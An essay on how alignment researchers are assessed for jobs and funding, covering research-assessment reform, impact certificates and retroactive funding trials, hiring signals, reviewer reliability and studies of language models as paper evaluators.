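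CNR also required a narrative CV, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose. DORA recommends this format for showing what an author contributed to a paper. At CNR, the narrative parts were worth 35 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the post, but metrics remained in use. A narrative CV may also reward people who write well about themselves. An employer could test this by having separate groups of reviewers score the same applicants from narrative and ordinary CVs, then checking which scores better predicted performance on a work trial.

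Surveys also show that plans are ahead of practice. Di Donato and colleagues cite a 2024 CoARA survey in which 70.9% of institutions said reform was planned or under way, but only 10.9% said they had fully implemented it. In a 2023 British survey, about 53% of the institutions that had both a responsible-assessment policy and a promotion policy reported inconsistencies between them. Institutions that answer such surveys probably care more about reform than most, so practice elsewhere may be further behind.

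By 2026 the CoARA agreement had 923 signatories. The earliest of them don't reach its five-year checkpoint until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call the agreement a failure. DORA has had much longer, but *Changing how we evaluate research is difficult, but not impossible*, which describes DORA's change of strategy, concedes that publishing recommendations and collecting signatures did not do enough to change how institutions assess research. DORA now also gives institutions practical help.

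In the UK's 2021 research assessment, experts graded the work and could consult citation data only in some subject areas. This matches the view in *The Metric Tide* that peer review should come first, but the UK already relied on expert panels before the report, so the arrangement can't be credited to it.

Some alignment researchers may already work under these commitments through a university or public funder. DORA's signatories include Cambridge and the research councils that make up UKRI, the UK's main public research funder (Ounsworth, *University signs the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment*, 2019). The CNR study suggests that applicants should ask any employer for its scoring criteria, whether or not it has signed.

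### Is expert judgement worth the cost?

Reading papers takes much longer than looking up a number. If 200 people apply for a job with 20 papers each, and an expert spends half an hour on each paper, reading them all would take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. *The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes* notes that committees also can't have an expert in every candidate's field.

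The reformers accept that careful assessment takes more resources. CoARA's signatories agree to set aside money or staff for the reform, and the agreement's annex suggests that assessing people less often could offset some of this. Employers can also take a quick first look to remove applicants who clearly don't fit the job, which would avoid most of the 300 hours needed to read three papers per applicant.

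When an employer uses a metric for the first cut, the share of strong applicants lost depends heavily on how many applicants the metric removes. Suppose the metric correlates with quality at 0.3 and both are jointly normal. An employer who keeps only the top tenth of applicants by the metric loses about three quarters of the best 5%, while one who removes only the bottom half loses about a quarter of them. Both losses are large, but the second may be acceptable when nobody has time to read everything.

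A more serious objection is that experts may favour their own students, friends or former colleagues. A researcher with no connections can at least point to citations from strangers. This bias is a real concern in alignment, where many people know each other.

Arabi, Ni and Hutchins (2025), in *Most researchers would receive more recognition if assessed by article-level metrics*, offer some support for this objection. For each of 50,422 biomedical researchers, they counted the papers published in journals with an impact factor of at least 15, then the papers in any journal that were cited more than the median paper in those high-impact journals. About 65% of researchers did better on the citation measure, and under 5% on the journal measure. Around half had never published in one of these high-impact journals.

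Those percentages exaggerate the benefit, because many more papers can pass the citation test than can appear in a few journals, while the number of jobs stays the same. When Arabi and colleagues ranked researchers against each other, 47.1% did better on citations and 27.8% on journals. Because the study compares one metric with another, it shows that citations can help researchers without papers in prestigious journals, but not that judging researchers by citations is fairer than having experts read their papers.

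Reformers reply that metrics have biases too. DORA points out that citing a paper is a personal decision, and that citation patterns favour prominent researchers and put women at a disadvantage. Wilsdon (2015), in *The metric tide is rising*, calls peer review the "least worst form of academic governance we have". Hicks and colleagues concede more to the critics and recommend metrics as a check on reviewers' biases. Their answer seems the best, because a committee that has to explain why it rejected a well-cited outsider will find it harder to favour a friend.

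### Applying the principles to one alignment job

Suppose a small non-profit wants someone to design tests for deceptive behaviour in language models. Carla is the seventh of 15 authors on a company paper with 2,000 citations. Dev has one preprint with 25 citations and an Alignment Forum post with 140 karma about a test that failed. The employer could apply the principles like this:

1. Before reading any applications, write down what the job requires, such as designing experiments and noticing when a result is misleading. Tell applicants how much numbers will count.
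2. Ask each applicant for up to three pieces of work in any format, with a short account of what they did on each.
3. Have two people read and score the work separately before they look at citations, karma or the names of employers and venues.
4. Use the numbers to question the scores. Compare Dev's 25 citations with those of preprints on the same topic from the same few months, and let him correct any that the database missed.
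5. A year later, check whether the scores predicted how well the new employee did, and change the criteria if they didn't.

An employer should give little weight to the 2,000 citations on Carla's paper until she explains what she contributed to it. If she designed the main experiment, the employer should give her credit for that, just as it would if the paper had 20 citations.

None of these statements was written with forum karma in mind. DORA's advice on altmetrics comes closest, because karma is also a weighted score that mixes different reasons for paying attention. But altmetrics mostly record attention from outside academia, whereas many Alignment Forum voters do alignment research themselves. DORA's advice to look at the reactions behind the score is still useful. If an engineer from another team commented that Dev's post had stopped them from making the same mistake, the employer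 can ask that engineer what happened.

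## Can impact certificates and retroactive funding replace research metrics?

Metrics appeal to funders partly because funders have to choose researchers before anyone knows how the next project will turn out. Retroactive funding pays for work after its results are known, so funders have less to guess. But most researchers can't work for two years without pay. Impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project's good effects, are an attempt to solve this problem. Investors can buy them early, and the researcher can live on that money until a funder pays for the results.

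### How a certificate pays for research

The process has three steps:

1. A researcher issues a certificate for a planned project.
2. An investor buys it, whole or in shares, and the researcher spends the money on the work.
3. A funder looks at the results, decides what they are worth and buys the certificate from the investor. If the project achieved nothing, the investor loses the money.

What an investor should offer depends on the chance of a sale ($p$), the price the funder would pay ($V$), the wait in years ($t$) and the yearly return the investor requires ($r$):

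$$P=\frac{p\,V}{(1+r)^t}$$

Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance that a funder will pay 100,000 dollars for a certificate in two years, and wants a return of 20% a year. The certificate is worth 0.1 × 100,000 / 1.2², or about 6,900 dollars today. If the project costs 15,000 dollars, the investor would need at least a 22% chance of a sale to cover it. Slow research is worth less to the investor because the payment comes later. If the funder needed ten years to judge the same project, the certificate would be worth only about 1,600 dollars.

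Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Impact Markets* (2022) explains how both funders and investors could gain. Suppose that projects against malaria cost 1 million dollars each and that one in four succeeds. A foundation that can't predict which will succeed spends an average of 4 million dollars per success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends 2 million. If the foundation buys a successful project's certificate for 3 million, it saves 1 million and the investor earns 1 million. Both gain only because the investor is better than the foundation at picking projects.

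### The first purchases

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, who proposed in *Certificates of impact* (2014) that a philanthropist should pay as much for a certificate as they would, with hindsight, have paid to get the result themselves.

Christiano and Katja Grace tried this in 2015 with the Impact Purchase, a project for which they set aside 10,000 dollars. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reports eight submissions, including research, translation and party planning. Christiano and Grace paid 600 dollars for half of the credit for Ben Kuhn's review of research on donation matching, and Kuhn told readers to consider the review only half as much of a good deed as before. They paid 400 dollars for 3% of the credit for organising parties to mark the end of a popular online Harry Potter story. These prices value the whole review at 1,200 dollars and the parties at about 13,300.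 Christiano and Grace chose whatever seemed to offer the most impact for the seller's asking price, and stressed that their evaluations were rough.

The Impact Purchase (2015) had spent half of its money after five rounds. For the last round, it cut the application to a one-sentence description, an optional link and a price. The sellers had already done the work, so these purchases were closer to small prizes than to a market with investors.

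### Did Optimism's voters reward popularity?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in 2021 that people find it easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful. The team behind Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum, committed its profits from handling transactions to experiments with this idea. In the first round, at the end of 2021, 24 voters divided 1 million dollars among projects that had already benefited the network. According to Optimism's *RetroPGF Round 1*, 58 of the 76 nominated projects received money, with a median award of 14,670 dollars. The third round gave out tokens worth over 100 million dollars, according to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Hails Optimism After $100 Million Funding To Developers*.

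Awards in the first round were spread far more evenly than citations are. The average was about 17,200 dollars, close to the median, and about 37,000 was enough to put a project in the top tenth. This is only weak evidence that voters weren't just rewarding well-known projects, because the voting rule could explain the even spread. The round used quadratic voting, in which a voter who spends four times as many credits on a project gives it only twice as many votes. This would have narrowed the gaps even if voters had favoured projects they had heard of. A proper test would compare the awards with assessments by specialists who didn't know how famous each project was.

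The choice of voters matters too. P2P Foundation's *Optimism* quotes Buterin on an internal debate about whether the voters should be a few experts or almost anyone who had taken a significant part in the network. Experts know the work better but are more likely to be friends with the people who did it. In a large electorate, few people have time to examine dozens of projects, and the rest may vote for names they recognise. *A social choice analysis of Optimism's retroactive project funding* recommends a voting rule under which nobody can gain by misstating their preferences, but this wouldn't help voters who don't know which projects were good.

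In its fourth round, in 2024, Optimism had voters weight measures of activity on its network, and a formula turned the weights into awards. Voters no longer had to judge every project separately, but the awards again depended on metrics that developers could game.

### What happened when Manifund added investors?

Manifund, a US non-profit whose founders wanted to create impact markets, has run several trials with investors. For the first, in 2023, Alexander promised at least 20,000 dollars to reward projects related to forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that investors spent 33,220 dollars on 18 projects. Six months later, five judges valued each project, and the median valuation set the price. The prices totalled 21,125 dollars. Only one project made a profit, a university course on rationality and effective altruism that an investor had bought for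 300 dollars and the judges valued at 7,500.

Alexander and Manifund's Austin Chen then raised their offers for two other projects they liked, which brought the total to $31,125. The founders of those two projects had kept 22% and 25% of the credit, so about $4,300 went to them. Investors received at most $26,800 and, as a group, still lost at least 19%.

The investors had also misjudged what the judges wanted. They put the most money, 8,000 dollars, into subsidising bets on a prediction market, and the judges struggled to see what this added. The investors rightly put nothing into the Base Rate Times, a site that presents forecasts like a newspaper. The judges would have paid 6,000 dollars for it, but the founder had valued it at 20,000 dollars, and investors would have lost money at that price. Alexander gave the trial 4 out of 10.

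Manifund (2024) describes three later trials:

| Trial | Money (US dollars) | Projects | Judges | What the organisers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting mini-grants, 2023 | 33,220 invested, 31,125 paid | 18 | Five people, including Alexander | It worked, but investors chose badly |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | 16,000 paid | 12 | Staff of the prediction site Manifold | A simple prize would have worked as well |
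| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2024 | 6,000 offered in prizes | 9 entries | ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Investors weren't interested |
| ACX Grants market, 2024 | About 50,000 invested | 12 | Five funders, due to judge in 2025 | Too few investors, too much complexity |

In the Manifold trial, the judges valued the projects every month, but fewer judges took part each time and the final valuations came a month late. The best projects had received no money from investors.

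The ACX Grants market offered investors only projects that Alexander had declined to fund directly. He had given $1.35 million to 33 others, including most of the obviously good ones, so the market was a hard test of investors' judgement. When few investors came forward, Manifund used a donor's money to give 24 volunteers $500 each to invest. The volunteers left thoughtful comments on the proposals, but some found the market extremely confusing and others disliked its emphasis on profit.

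Manifund concluded that it still hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. That is a serious problem, because the case for certificates depends on investors choosing better than funders. The trials are good evidence against small markets but weak evidence about large ones, because the sums may have been too small to attract good investors. Someone who spends ten hours studying proposals and earns an extra 20% on a $500 investment makes $10 an hour.

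None of the four trials was about alignment. The closest attempt was Manifund's offer of certificates for entries to an AI essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. Manifund had no official partnership in time, and none of the winning essays came through its site. Manifund mostly funded alignment research in other ways. In 2023, it paid 1.57 million dollars to 27 technical AI safety projects, while its two largest certificate rounds were about forecasting.

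### What are alignment funders doing now?

In *What happened to impact markets?* (2026), one of Manifund's founders describes proposing a session on impact markets at a conference whose speakers included Christiano and Alexander, but nobody signed up. The founder still considers these markets the best way yet found to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but concedes that the plan to prove this with small trials didn't work. Manifund now plans to run demonstrations with play money, partly to persuade AI safety donors to trust its impact estimates.

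In a reply to a reader in *What happened to impact markets*, the founder also suggests a simpler alternative. A research group could set itself up as an ordinary company, so existing company law would cover who owns what. Small funders would buy shares in it, and a large funder would later pay the company a prize for good work or buy shares at a higher price.

Some alignment funders already judge grants after making them, without using tradable certificates. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators", including the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and David Krueger, who recommend quick grants from a combined budget of about $20 million. A panel later judges each grant, and its verdict determines how much the speculator can give away next.

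In the fund's example, Alice has a budget of 200,000 dollars and recommends a grant of 50,000, which leaves 150,000. The panel decides that the grant was worth the same as 33,000 of the round's most valuable dollars. The donor has chosen to multiply all such values by three, so Alice's budget grows by 99,000 dollars to 249,000. She never receives any of this money herself. If she sits on the panel, the fund ignores her own ratings when it values her grant.

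*Lightcone Commons* (2026), a new funding platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong, has a similar arrangement. If someone gives a project an early grant of 10,000 dollars, the first 10,000 that the next funding round allocates to it goes back into that person's grant budget. The organisation expects to distribute 15 to 25 million dollars in the platform's first round, much of it for work on risks from AI, and plans to announce the recommendations by 22 October 2026.

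Both schemes reward people who find good projects early. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) tries to show how large that reward could be in a full market. Its example is Timaeus, an alignment research group that raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 through Manifund. In 2026 Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from the funder Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant and calculates a return of 53 times the 2023 funding.

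The 20% share is a guess. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. A 50% share would raise the return to 133 times, while a 5% share would lower it to 13 times. The calculation also treats a large grant as proof that the earlier research was valuable. The Dutch study of researchers who narrowly won grants found that early funding can lead to more funding without any sign of better work.

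### Investors don't pay for harm

Suppose a project is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 200 units of harm. Its expected value is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50, so nobody should fund it. But a certificate can't be worth less than zero, because nobody can make its holder pay for the damage. The holder's expected payout is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and an investor who cares only about profit will buy the certificate at any price well below that. Alignment methods that also speed up AI development could fit this pattern.

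Ofer and Cotton-Barratt raise this objection in *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022). Their main remedy is for the final buyer to consider the harm a project could have done, even if it turned out well. In the example, a buyer who paid no more than the project's expected value at the start would pay nothing. The remedy works only if every buyer adopts it, since investors need just one who doesn't. It also brings back some of the forecasting that retroactive funding was meant to avoid, though Astral Codex Ten argues that spotting a serious danger is probably easier than predicting success.

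The market's organisers could also refuse to list dangerous projects, or require investors to leave a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm. The deposit would have to be at least 100 units to remove the incentive in the example, because the project could earn that much. Few investors would tie up that much money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund limits the problem by letting its speculators gain influence, but not personal wealth, from a lucky gamble.

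### Will anyone buy, and who gets paid?

Investors also risk the buyer disappearing or changing priorities. If there is only a 50% chance that the funder will still be buying in two years, the value of the certificate in the first example falls from about 6,900 dollars to 3,500. A fixed budget also limits total payouts. If a funder promises 1 million dollars and investors put in 10 million, investors will get back 10% of their money on average, however good the projects are.

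Astral Codex Ten suggests limiting how much people can invest, recruiting several independent buyers, and publishing what a funder would have paid for a list of past projects. A funder could also announce prices in advance, such as $500 for each person a course teaches about rationality, but then the easiest way to earn the money would be to teach each person just enough to count.

Credit is also hard to sell. A team has to agree on how to divide ownership of a joint project, and author lists are a poor guide. Even a researcher who worked alone can't hand over all the credit. If someone cured malaria and sold the certificate, Harvard wouldn't make the buyer head of its biology department. Alexander considers letting people sell only the credit for funding the work, so that the researchers always keep the credit for doing it.

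He is undecided about whether researchers should get rich. If they sell half of the credit to cover their costs and later sell the other half to the funder for the same price, the funder ends up paying twice the project's costs. One reader of his draft mentioned an AI safety researcher who earned an ordinary engineer's salary but whose work foundations might value at $10 million a year. A market could raise that researcher's pay more than tenfold without producing any more research. It might also attract talented people who would otherwise work elsewhere, but none of the trials was large enough to test this.

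Researchers without savings have a more immediate problem if investors don't appear. Christiano and Grace (2015) accept in *Projections vs. Evaluations* that start-up money is still hard to find when funders pay afterwards. They suggest, among other things, that people begin with small projects and use the proceeds for larger ones, or pay for the work themselves. Both options favour people who can afford to wait for payment. The law also limits who can invest. A lawyer told Alexander that certificates were unregistered securities, which in the US could be sold only to accredited investors, roughly people who earn more than 200,000 dollars a year. Manifund later planned to let others trade with money that they could spend only on charity.

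### Someone still has to judge the research

Certificates can't replace metrics, because the final buyer still needs some way to decide what the research was worth. Christiano acknowledged in his original post that valuing a certificate is just as subjective as valuing the work behind it. Hindsight helps most when success is obvious, as in Alexander's example of penicillin. But an alignment method for systems that don't exist yet may still be untested when the investor wants to be paid.

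The judges in the 2023 trial disagreed widely even about small projects. One valued a scheme to fund investigative journalism in India at 50,000 dollars, more than twice what the others assigned to all 18 projects combined. The median valuation was 1,000 dollars. The scheme wasn't finished, so the judges still had to predict its success. Alexander roughly estimated that the university course could be worth 100,000 dollars, but most judges put it between 5,000 and 10,000. Chen also had conflicts of interest as an investor, a judge and a final buyer for the same betting app.

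A buyer who can't judge the work directly will look for a proxy. According to a summary of Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Rounds 1* they valued projects partly by estimating how much money each had led other people to donate. If an alignment funder relied on citations, investors would buy certificates for papers they expected to be cited. The certificate's price would then be a forecast of a citation count, so it would have all the faults of the count plus the investors' forecasting errors.

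A funder can benefit from hindsight without creating a market. It could set aside a tenth of its budget, choose 20 alignment projects from three years ago, including some with few citations, and pay specialists to examine them. The researchers behind the best projects would get unrestricted money for their next project. Early backers of those projects could get a larger budget for making grants, as speculators do at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

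## What do hiring managers and funders use besides metrics, and does it work better?

Hiring managers, research leads and funders in alignment say they learn most about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a trusted colleague who has. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 of them in late 2025, and they found credentials, interviews and even publications less informative. The reason was a shortage of senior researchers. An organisation that can't spare anyone to supervise a weak hire wants to be sure before it makes an offer.

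MATS describes its report as interview impressions, not a quantitative study. It also has an interest in the answer, because many candidates earn such references in fellowships like its own. Although MATS interviewed funders, its findings are about hiring, so they are little evidence of how funders choose grants.

Other accounts give more weight to public work. For *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people who run AI safety organisations. They urged job seekers to publish what they make, including blog posts and small projects, and to meet people at events. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers wanted people who had a strong track record and could work independently. It describes a typical research lead as a recognised expert with publications, so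 papers may matter more for senior jobs. BlueDot runs courses and recommends one at the end of the article.

A researcher who ran several hiring rounds at Apollo Research looked above all for good past work close to the job. A candidate who had spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code would give the researcher far more to judge than one who had equally good ideas but no project. Finishing the project shows both skill and persistence.

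These accounts describe what evaluators say they prefer, and none tests whether the candidates who looked best by these signals went on to do the best research. When a reader asked MATS how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked. Stated preferences can also differ from behaviour. A manager may sincerely rate references above publications but still use a list of publications to decide whose references to request.

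### References and the small network

A reference is most useful when the evaluator knows how the referee's earlier recommendations turned out. MATS's interviewees gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

This puts outsiders at a disadvantage even if nobody is biased against them. Suppose two equally good candidates each have a referee who places them two standard deviations above average. The evaluator knows the first referee well, and that referee's ratings correlate with quality at 0.6. The second referee is a professor the evaluator doesn't know, so the evaluator assumes a correlation of only 0.2. Multiplying each rating by its correlation, as in the earlier calculation for metrics, gives expected qualities of 1.2 and 0.4. The professor would have to place the second candidate six standard deviations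 above average to match the first.

Candidates usually need some access to the field before they can get a reference from a well-known researcher. A hiring round at the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) suggests how much existing connections may matter. Muehlhauser reports in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* that 90% of the 58 applicants who did best on its work tests had heard about the job from several sources in the foundation's existing networks. None came from cold outreach. The foundation graded the tests blind, so favouritism by graders probably doesn't explain this. But Muehlhauser doesn't say what share of all applicants came through the same networks, and if it was also about 90%, well-connected applicants did no better than anyone else.

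Some of MATS's interviewees wanted every fellow to leave with a standard evaluation from their mentor, covering communication, speed, independence and "research taste" (the ability to pick promising questions). This would make references easier to compare, but it wouldn't help people who never got into a fellowship.

### Work tests and trials

Work tests give outsiders a better chance. One mentor who selects MATS fellows with a ten-hour task says it is far more informative than a CV, and accepts many applicants whose CVs look mediocre. Apollo's interviewer thought even an hour could be enough to expose someone pretending to be a good machine-learning engineer. But both were judging their own methods, and neither could see how the people they rejected would have done in the job.

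Open Philanthropy's experience was less encouraging. Its applicants went through a CV screen, three remote work tests and an interview, and then 12 of them did a three-month paid trial. The foundation hired four of the 12, plus one applicant whose test results were so good that no trial was required. Staff usually didn't feel they could tell who would suit the job until about two months into the trial, and Muehlhauser doubted that they could shorten this to less than four to six weeks. The foundation paid for up to 36 months of trial work to make four hires. One of its tests may also have rewarded applicants for already knowing certain ideas, which would give insiders another advantage.

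Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people. By Open Philanthropy's estimate, a trial only starts to become informative at about four weeks. But it was hiring generalists for work it had not yet defined well. An engineer hired to fix bugs in an evaluation library will probably show their ability much sooner. Someone hired to choose their own research questions may need longer, and several organisations told MATS that even three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

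### How many people should read the papers?

Reading a candidate's best two or three papers can reveal things that no metric does, such as whether an experiment supports the claim the authors make from it. One reader's opinion is noisy, however. In the NeurIPS consistency experiments, the average scores of two committees, each with about three reviewers per paper, correlated at only about 0.55. If the reviewers formed their opinions independently, two single reviewers would correlate at about 0.29. The average score of $n$ reviewers would then correlate with the average of a very large panel at

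$$\sqrt{\frac{0.29\,n}{1+0.29\,(n-1)}}$$

| Independent readers | Correlation with a very large panel |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Adding a second reader improves the result more than adding any later one. Readers need to score the papers before discussing them, or others may adopt the first confident opinion and it will be counted several times. Even a large panel can be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove a prejudice its members share.

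It helps to ask reviewers for several separate scores. The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate research in public, asks them to rate a paper's evidence, methods, clarity, openness and relevance to global priorities, each with a range of uncertainty. *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research* (Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang, 2025) describes the system. If two experts disagree about a grant applicant's paper, separate scores show a funder whether they dispute the methods or think the question doesn't matter, which a single overall score would hide.

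### Can panels predict which grants will succeed?

The best data on this question come from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose panels rank grant applications by percentile, with 0 the best. An analysis of more than 130,000 grants the NIH funded from 1980 to 2008 found that better-ranked grants led to more publications and citations, even among applicants with similar publication records, past grants and institutions. A rank one standard deviation worse, or about 10 percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations. This is the clearest evidence that expert judgement adds to metrics, because the panels recognised something that wasn't in the applicants' track records.

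Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants ranked in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds any others. Among these, rank explained about 1% of the variation in citations. A randomly chosen grant from the more cited half would have a better rank than one from the less cited half only 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect rank of 0, 17% received no citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that panels could just identify the top 20% of applications, and the agency could then choose among them by lottery or according to its priorities.

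Range restriction explains much of this result, because Fang and colleagues could study only funded applications, whose ranks cover just part of the full range from 0 to 100. Their straight-line fit explained about 0.8% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.09. If the same straight-line relationship held across all applications, the usual correction would give a correlation of about 0.4. Nobody can check this, since rejected applications have no grant whose papers could be cited.

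Explaining 1% of the variation can also matter more than it sounds. In Fang and colleagues' fit, each one-point improvement in percentile rank went with 9.6 more citations, so grants at the 5th percentile would average about 96 more citations than grants at the 15th. The average grant in the full data had 291. Some of that gap may come from changes in citation habits over the decades, and the advantage was clearest for the very best ranks. Still, a funder that makes hundreds of grants would probably gain by following the panel's rankings, while one choosing three alignment projects from a shortlist of ten would probably never notice a difference in results if it used a lottery instead.

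### Language models as evaluators

Expert reading takes a lot of time, so researchers have tested whether language models can do some of it. In *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used data from a platform where biomedical experts recommend papers. They gave models only titles and abstracts, and asked them to separate papers that at least three experts had recommended from papers in the same journal issues that nobody had. A model trained on examples was right 84% of the time, and the best untrained model, GPT-5, was right 72% of the time. Calling every paper recommended would have been right 53% of the time. When models had to guess which of three grades an expert had given a recommended paper, the best was right only 46% of the time, compared with about 33% by chance.

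*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three large language models with confidential reviews of 58 articles by colleagues in the authors' own department. The models' scores correlated moderately with the reviewers', and about as well from the abstract alone as from the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the scores rather than evaluating the research. The models also avoided low scores. When a reviewer thought a study's results mattered only locally, the models praised it for addressing a crucial issue.

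A language model's guess at a paper's quality may still be as useful as a citation count. Thelwall and Mohammadi (2026), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, summarise earlier tests in which ChatGPT's scores agreed with a proxy for expert scores better than citation indicators did in most fields. In their own tests, on 2,780 papers in health and the life sciences, averaging several scores from the same model helped, but models that reason step by step had no clear advantage. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the accuracy results may be out of date.

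Newer models still respond to style. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (*Style over Substance?*, 2026) had a language model write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, with the same scientific content. All six models that reviewed them favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the confident version the higher score for 40% of papers and the cautious version for 6%. For 21% of papers, it would have accepted only the confident version. Whether the English sounded native made little difference.

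The cautious versions were extreme, with about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, and a human reviewer might also read them as making weaker claims. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the originals, while only two scored the confident versions significantly higher. Cautious wording therefore hurts an author more than boastful wording helps. This is a problem in alignment, where honest authors often have to admit that a result from a small test model may not apply to a more capable one.

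Other studies suggest that models reward conventional presentation. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that they prefer papers written by language models, and that polishing a human-written paper with one raises its score. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that in several scientific and medical fields, ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts with more complex language, although such papers weren't generally cited more. An applicant can polish an abstract in minutes, so these scores would be easy to game once money depended on them. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite evidence that models favour some affiliations and publication histories, which is a good reason to remove names before asking a model for a score.

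Training a model to predict citations directly doesn't solve the problem. *ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a model on 1,000 papers that AI conferences had rejected and other venues later published. The model's ratings correlated with citations at 0.78, compared with 0.49 for the human reviewers. The 0.49 figure is odd, because reviewers' average scores barely differed between the most cited tenth of these papers (5.3) and the least cited tenth (5.1). Even if both correlations are right, the model forecasts citations, including whatever part of them comes from fashion.

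The safest way to use a language model is to generate additional objections that a person then checks. If one objection is that a paper lacks a control experiment, an expert can look for the experiment in a minute or two. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, when a model was given only the abstract, some of the things it listed as missing were in the full paper.

### Combining signals

Since each signal is weak, an evaluator should use several that overlap as little as possible. The earlier formula for two metrics extends to any number. If $k$ measures on the same scale each correlate with quality at $r$ and with each other at $\rho$, their average correlates with quality at

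$$R=r\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $r=0.3$, this gives:

| Number of measures | Unrelated to each other | Correlated at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

An evaluator who already has citation counts and adds a second popularity measure, such as karma, might be in the right-hand column. In that case, the second measure raises the chance of picking the better of two candidates from 60% to 61%. Adding an unrelated measure that is no more accurate, perhaps a work test, raises it to 64% instead. However many measures from the right-hand column the evaluator averages, the the result can never correlate with quality above 0.39, which is lower than the correlation from averaging two unrelated measures.

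Popularity measures can also outvote better evidence. Here are two invented applicants, with scores in standard deviations from the average applicant:

| | Elena | Farid |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Karma | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Work test | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| Simple average | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Expected quality | 0.26 | 0.41 |

The simple average puts Elena ahead because it counts her popularity twice, once through citations and once through karma. The last row adjusts for this overlap and puts Farid ahead. It assumes that each measure correlates with quality at 0.3, that citations and karma correlate with each other at 0.6, and that the work test is unrelated to both. The best weights are then 0.19 for citations, 0.19 for karma and 0.30 for the work test. An evaluator who doesn't want to calculate weights can average citations and karma first, then average the result with the work test,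 which also puts Farid ahead.

Language models could be useful here even if they are worse judges than people. In Huang and Zhou's ICLR comparison, the best model-based method predicted citations less well than human reviewers did, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.24 with the reviewers' scores. The best weighted combination of both sets of scores would correlate with citations at about 0.62, up from 0.57 for the reviewers alone.

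Employers rarely know how well any signal tracks quality, because finding out would take years of records on the people they hired and some way to follow those they didn't. Measuring the overlap between signals is much easier. With a spreadsheet of past applicants, they can check whether citations, karma, references and test scores are correlated, and drop a signal that mostly repeats another.
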